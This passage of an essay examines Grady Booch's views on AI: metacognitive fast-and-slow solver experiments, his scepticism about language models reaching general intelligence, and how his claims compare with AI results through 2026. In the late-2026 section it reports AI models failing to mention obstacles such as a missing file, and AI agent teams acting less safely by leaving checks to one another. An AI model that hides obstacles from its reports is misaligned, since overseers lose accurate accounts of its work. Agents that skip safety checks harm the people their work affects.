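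The combined system does better when the fast solver makes a quarter of its moves at random, which helps it escape from loops. It then averages a score of −122, 9.4 moves and 70 milliseconds, and beats the slow solver on every measure. When the researchers raised its risk aversion from the lowest setting to the highest, it used the slow solver for 34% of moves instead of 22%, and broke about half as many constraints.

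These results depend heavily on the set-up, however. In additional runs with three penalised moves instead of four, the slow solver alone averaged −40. The combined system, with the same partly random fast solver and the standard setting, averaged −104, which is much worse, although it took less than half the time. When the fast solver moved entirely at random, the combined system still accepted most of its moves and averaged −430. A good metacognitive module should have detected that the fast solver was useless and stopped relying on it. The module largely did so in the main experiment, which makes its failure in the additional runs harder to explain.

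### Stacking blocks and tracking beliefs

Planning is a harder test because the system has to produce a sequence of actions. In *Fast and Slow Planning*, Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023) tested it on 700 problems that required stacking 4 to 13 blocks, with a limit of 60 seconds per problem. The slow solver was Fast Downward, an established planning program. The fast solver either reused the plan from the most similar earlier problem or used Plansformer, a language model trained on planning problems. The best combination of fast and slow solvers solved 671 problems, compared with 586 for Fast Downward alone, but took longer on average (18.5 seconds versus 12.3).

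But a plan counted as solving a problem even if it reached only half of the goals. Fast Downward either finds a complete plan or fails, so this rule helped only the combined system. The combined system's published average was 90% of the goals across all 700 problems, equivalent to about 630 complete solutions. If it reached at least half the goals in each of the 671 problems counted as solved, it can have reached all the goals in no more than about 596. By this rough estimate, its lead over Fast Downward in complete plans was around ten at most, rather than 85.

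The second set of problems concerned knowledge. Several agents in two rooms try to learn whether a coin in a locked box shows heads or tails, and a typical goal is that one agent knows the answer and another knows that the first one knows. This is the kind of reasoning Booch's theory of mind calls for. An existing solver managed 149 of 240 problems within 90 seconds each, and the best combination managed 222, taking about a third as long on average. A version that picked an old plan at random as its fast answer managed 181, so nearly half of the improvement required no skill in choosing a plan. Fabiano and colleagues reasonably reply that a partial plan may be better than none, and that some of the problems have no complete solution.

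The 2025 study by Fabiano, Ganapini and colleagues is more convincing because it counts complete plans and tests each solver alone. It covers 600 problems of six kinds and adds a second "slow" solver, LPG, which runs quickly but often finds longer plans than necessary.

| | Complete plans | Shortest plans | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plansformer alone | 71% | 68% | 2.2 s |
| Fast Downward alone | 76% | 76% | 17.1 s |
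| Plansformer with Fast Downward | 84% | 81% | 8.7 s |
| LPG alone | 100% | 46% | 0.7 s |
| Plansformer with LPG | 100% | 76% | 2.4 s |

Adding Plansformer to Fast Downward gave more complete plans and more of the shortest plans, in about half the average time. This is the clearest evidence that the approach works. LPG solved every problem by itself and was quicker than the solver meant to be fast. Adding Plansformer to LPG produced shorter plans but took longer. The extra time may not always be worthwhile, but a robot that has to carry out every step would probably benefit, since moving takes much longer than computing.

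### Language models with a checker

Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, used language models as both the fast and the slow solver. The fast solver was Granite 3.3, a small IBM model, and the slow one was a small version of DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points shared a colour. On networks of 25 points, the combined system succeeded 42% of the time and the reasoning model alone 2%. On a test of repairing faulty programs, the combined system fixed 70% of the Python programs and 73% of the C++ programs, compared with 37% and 40% for the reasoning model.

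The fast model proposes an answer, and a checker scores it. For colouring, the score is the share of links whose two ends have different colours, so 1 means a correct solution. If the score is too low, the module shows the model which links are wrong and lets it try again. After a set number of attempts, or if the answers stop improving, the module calls the reasoning model.

Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether it helped to show the reasoning model the failed attempts. It helped with program repair but made colouring worse. They suggest that a faulty program usually needs a small local change, so a near miss is a useful starting point, whereas a bad colouring may need a fresh start.

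The comparison favours the combined system, because the reasoning model alone had neither the checker's feedback nor repeated attempts. A fairer test would give both the same feedback and number of tries. The checker also does much of what the word "metacognition" suggests the system does for itself. It applies an exact rule to check colouring and runs hidden tests to check program repairs. Booch's elder-care assistant would have no comparable way to check whether a late breakfast was a reason to worry.

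## Why Booch doubts that current AI leads to general intelligence

The fast-and-slow experiments did not test how far a machine's abilities could extend beyond its original task. Booch discussed that question in early 2023 in a written exchange with Marcus, who shares his low opinion of language models. They largely agreed about what such models lacked, including common sense and a grasp of cause and effect, but disagreed about when AGI would arrive. Marcus thought it would quite possibly arrive before the end of the century, while Booch expected it to take "a few generations".

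The gap may be smaller than it sounds, since three generations of 25 years make 75 years, the period Marcus had in mind. Booch gave a much longer forecast in March 2023, when the technology magazine InfoWorld asked him whether we would ever see conscious machines. Slashdot's *Programming Pioneer Grady Booch on Functional Programming, Web3, and Conscious Machines* quotes his reply that synthetic minds will come, but not in the lifetime of the interviewer or the interviewer's children or grandchildren. A person aged 30 in 2023 could have a grandchild born in the 2050s who lives into the 2130s, so this rules out such minds for over a century. The question was about consciousness, though, and he may have expected general intelligence sooner.

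Booch expects synthetic minds eventually because, he told InfoWorld, experience has convinced him that the mind is computable. A Slashdot reader asked what experience could show that, given how little anyone knows about consciousness, and suggested that Booch should have called it a belief. The objection is fair, but it hardly affects his forecast of when synthetic minds will arrive. If the mind is computable, someone could eventually build one, but that leaves the date open.

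### A spectrum from intelligence to sapience

Booch finds the term "AGI" too vague, so he described a spectrum to Marcus instead. It starts with intelligence, by which he means reasoning and learning. Consciousness and self-consciousness come next, and he expected breakthroughs there in memory and in how machines represent the world, other beings and themselves. Sentience and sapience are at the far end. He didn't define either term, but sentience usually means the capacity to feel, and sapience roughly means wisdom.

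Booch said that transformers, the networks behind language models, were not enough to reach general intelligence, and that more data and computing power would not be enough either. He said the field still had to work on planning, decision-making, goals, agency and the choice of actions, as well as metacognition and "mechanisms for subjective experience".

This list mixes abilities that anyone can test with inner experience, which nobody knows how to test. A program can plan a delivery route without feeling anything. Marcus asked whether Booch meant that AGI has to wait for sentient AI, and said he saw no clear criteria for sentience. Marcus's own standard for AGI was flexibility and reliability comparable to a person's. The computer in *Star Trek* would meet that standard whether or not it feels anything.

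Booch never quite answered. He replied that all these terms were imprecise, then endorsed a definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who describe intelligence as the ability of an agent (anything that acts) to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition requires neither feelings nor a body. If he accepts it, the upper end of his spectrum may be a reason to expect a long wait for a mind with experiences, but not for general intelligence.

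His remaining argument is about integration. He expected interesting progress on every part of a mind within a decade, but thought nobody knew how to join the parts into a whole. "This is a problem of architecture," he wrote, and Marcus agreed that integration was a huge unsolved problem. Booch names embodiment as one hard problem among several, and someone could reject all his views on the body and still accept this argument.

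Booch admitted to Marcus that he was biased, since a systems architect naturally sees AI's problems as architectural. His own design left learning and conflicts between goals largely unresolved, which is a reason to take that admission seriously.

### How long the missing parts might take

Booch, a historian of computing, reminded Marcus how often researchers had thought they were close to artificial intelligence. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell expected to reach it through formal logic, and Edward Feigenbaum through rules that captured expert knowledge. This record shows that experts predict AI badly. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a confident date, but it should also make Booch less sure that general intelligence will take generations.

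He also argued from evolution, which he said took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to us. Biologists generally put the first neurons more than 500 million years ago, but a longer period would not strengthen his argument much, because evolution was not directed towards building a mind and could test changes only as fast as animals reproduced. Birds took tens of millions of years to evolve flight from ground-living dinosaurs, while the Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in 1903, four years after flying a test kite. Booch wrote in a June 2025 post, which the page *Grady Booch* reproduces, that evolution reached the embodied mind through billions of failed experiments and dead ends, but engineers don't have to repeat them.

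The roboticist Hans Moravec made a better version of the argument in the 1980s. He suggested that the abilities evolution had refined for longest, such as seeing and moving, would be the hardest to engineer, and that abstract reasoning would be easier because it is so recent. On this view, evolutionary time indicates which problems are hard, but not how many years engineers will need to solve them. This version would suit Booch well, because the hard problems are the ones that involve a body.

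His other biological example is the common worm. He told Marcus that researchers have mapped its entire nervous system, but nobody has built armies of artificial worms. This is a sensible warning to anyone who hopes to copy a brain from its wiring diagram, but it has little force against other ways of building intelligence.

Marcus replied that a field can move quickly once somebody finds the key idea. Oswald Avery showed in 1944 that genes are made of DNA, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out its structure in 1953, and by 1983, less than 40 years after Avery's discovery, Kary Mullis had a method for copying it in the laboratory. However, Marcus counts only from the breakthrough. Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in 1866, 78 years before Avery's discovery, which is slightly longer than the 75 years Marcus allows for AGI. Whether this history supports Marcus or Booch depends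 on whether AI in 2023 was closer to where genetics stood in 1944 or in 1866.

Marcus also calculated that if AGI needs seven discoveries and the field makes one a decade, it would arrive in 70 years, or about 2093. If it needs eight, it would arrive after the end of the century. Nobody knows the right number, and researchers may well make several discoveries at once. So a long list of missing parts isn't enough to justify Booch's forecast. He would also have to show that the parts must come one after another, or that combining them will take far longer than finding them, and he did neither.

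### His position from 2024 to 2026

By December 2024 Booch had become more dismissive. In the interview that Coconote transcribed, he said that language models do not reason or understand, and that scaling was already reaching its limits. He added that anyone who has to build a nuclear power plant to run a system probably has the wrong architecture. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so he was right that the models are wasteful. But a wasteful design can still work, as early steam engines did when they pumped water out of mines despite wasting nearly all their fuel.

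He also told his interviewer that language models work mostly through text and have very little sensory input. This was already going out of date, since GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May, could take in speech and images. According to Coconote, he said that many kinds of intelligence exist but that the human kind "grew because of our embodiment". This is much weaker than his 2017 statement that true intelligence requires a body, since it leaves open that a machine might become intelligent without one.

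In August 2025 Booch gave another long interview, Rock the JVM's *Grady Booch on Software Architecture, Effective Communication, and Computing*. One chapter is titled "LLMs as statistical systems, not truth machines". The contrast isn't entirely clear, because a system trained on statistics can still produce true answers. To establish the point, Booch needed to name something that such a system could never do.

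On the podcast Oxide and Friends in February 2026, Booch said that language models can do induction, which generalises from cases, and deduction, which works out what follows from premises. But he said that their architecture makes them incapable of abduction, which he defined as producing theories from data. A doctor who infers measles from a rash and a fever is doing a simple kind of abduction. Granting the models induction and deduction was a large concession, because 14 months earlier he had said that they do not reason.

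Booch gave the example of a language model trained on all the scientific literature up to the mid-1800s, which he said would never have discovered cells and viruses. Cells don't fit the example, because the model's training data would have covered them. Robert Hooke described cells in 1665, and by the 1840s biologists had a theory that plants and animals consist of them. Viruses were still unknown. Researchers found them in the 1890s by passing sap from diseased tobacco plants through a filter that held back bacteria and showing that the sap still infected healthy plants. Nobody could have learned that from the existing literature in 1850, however good they were at abduction. The example is therefore an argument for letting an AI run experiments, which is closer to Booch's case for embodiment than to a limit on reasoning.

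Three days before that podcast came out, The Pragmatic Engineer published an interview in which Booch responded to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that software engineering would be automatable within 12 months. Booch thought this profoundly wrong, because engineers balance human, economic and technical demands, and writing code is only part of that. He said tools like the code editor Cursor had learned mostly from problems programmers had solved many times before. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering* applies the remark to Claude as well, but in the recording Booch says "cursor and the like".

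Booch was happy to use AI tools himself. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that he had asked Cursor for the simplest possible diagram in D3, a graphics library he had never used, and then refined it in plain English. He thought this worked only because other people had done similar things hundreds of times. He also called today's AI "disembodied" and advised people who build teams of AI agents to read Minsky. His advice needs some adapting because Minsky's agents are much simpler than today's.

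### His claims beside the AI of late 2026

Later results have weakened Booch's claim about familiar problems. Jarred Sumner (July 2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Booch could reply that translating code is a familiar kind of job and that an engineer was still in charge. He would have more trouble explaining *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), in which Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how fast any program can solve certain basic problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. Nobody had the answer before, so the model cannot have learned it from repeated examples.

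He might reply, with some justification, that the model recombined known techniques. When OpenAI's AI proved that a central theory of particle physics is mathematically well defined, the experts who checked the proof noted how much it owed to earlier human work (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). But human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so this does not distinguish them from the AI.

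A proof is mostly deduction, which Booch allows that language models can do, so these results don't settle the question of abduction. Computer security is a better test because an intruder has to form a theory from data by noticing something odd, guessing at the flaw behind it and testing the guess. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models did original security research and took over a simulated company network unaided in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Even so, Booch's claim that language models are incapable of abduction has failed, unless he means only theories on the scale of the discovery of viruses.

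The same result undermines his calm about superintelligence. He told Oxide and Friends that he does not worry about it because language models are limited, and that he worries about billionaires who use AI to gain power. A machine can break into a hospital's computers without discovering anything as important as a virus. In 2023 he told Marcus that he would be frightened if an artificial intelligence appeared within a single generation, because people were unprepared for it. His calm therefore depends heavily on his forecast.

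Booch was wrong to expect progress to run out, though he may be right that scale alone was not enough. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues found in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025) that the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), which suggests that the approach was not close to its limits. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains, which supports Booch's doubt about scale alone.

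He was also wrong about goals and agency, or at least expected progress to be far slower than it was. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative. This is agency in the sense of his patent, achieved without a robot, avatar or room. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours. Such work requires planning, though a success rate below half is consistent with his doubts about reliability.

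Booch calls language models "unreliable narrators", a complaint that has held up well. In two of OpenAI's tests, its newest models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, November 2026). Booch had told Marcus that it would be a momentous shift when an AI could recognise that it did not know how to do something and then work out how. Agents already do some of this when they test their own code and fix the errors, but an agent that doesn't mention a missing file is not doing it dependably.

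Integration also remains a problem, at least when many agents work together. Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent, largely because each agent checks less and leaves problems to the others. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, but group chats did not reliably do so. A group chat is rather like a blackboard, and the lead is a little like the control component that Booch's design lacked. The findings support his view that architecture matters, but they do not suggest that general intelligence is generations away, since the researchers found a fix that would take minutes to set up.

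Booch's forecast about synthetic minds cannot be tested as he worded it, because it requires subjective experience and he does not say how anyone could recognise that in a machine. If an AI in 2040 said it was conscious, he could deny it and keep his forecast, whatever the machine could do.

### The crane, the shop and the kitchen

Booch offered Marcus one observable test, which Marcus liked enough to bet a pizza on. Booch said that an AI can learn many video games, but that considerable work remains before it can transfer its skills to a completely different domain. His examples were controlling a crane in a shipyard, finding its way through New York to shop, and cooking a meal in a kitchen it has never seen.

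Neither of them said whether one system must do all three jobs, how much practice with cranes it may have first, or how good the meal has to be. The test is only interesting if a single system has to pass all three parts, because a separate machine for each job would show good engineering but no transfer of skills.

Specialised machines have made progress on parts of it. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). But California barred them from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure, the sort of unfamiliar situation Booch had in mind. The robotics company Physical Intelligence showed in *π0.5* (2025) that its robots could clean kitchens and bedrooms that were not in their training data. Later that year, in *π\*0.6*, it taught robots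 to make espresso and fold laundry more reliably through practice at each job. Cleaning an unfamiliar kitchen is much harder than it sounds and requires real generalisation, but it is still some way short of cooking dinner there. A robot that needs practice at each new job is also not yet transferring its skills from one job to another.

The test also assumes part of what Booch wants to prove. An AI without hands fails in the kitchen however much it understands about cooking. A person paralysed from the neck down couldn't make the meal either, but she could tell somebody else how to make it. A fairer test of general intelligence would let the AI watch through a camera and direct a person who can't cook. If it produced a decent dinner that way but failed with a robot's arms, the problem would be its skill in using a body. If it failed both ways, Booch's doubts about its intelligence would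 seem much more justified.
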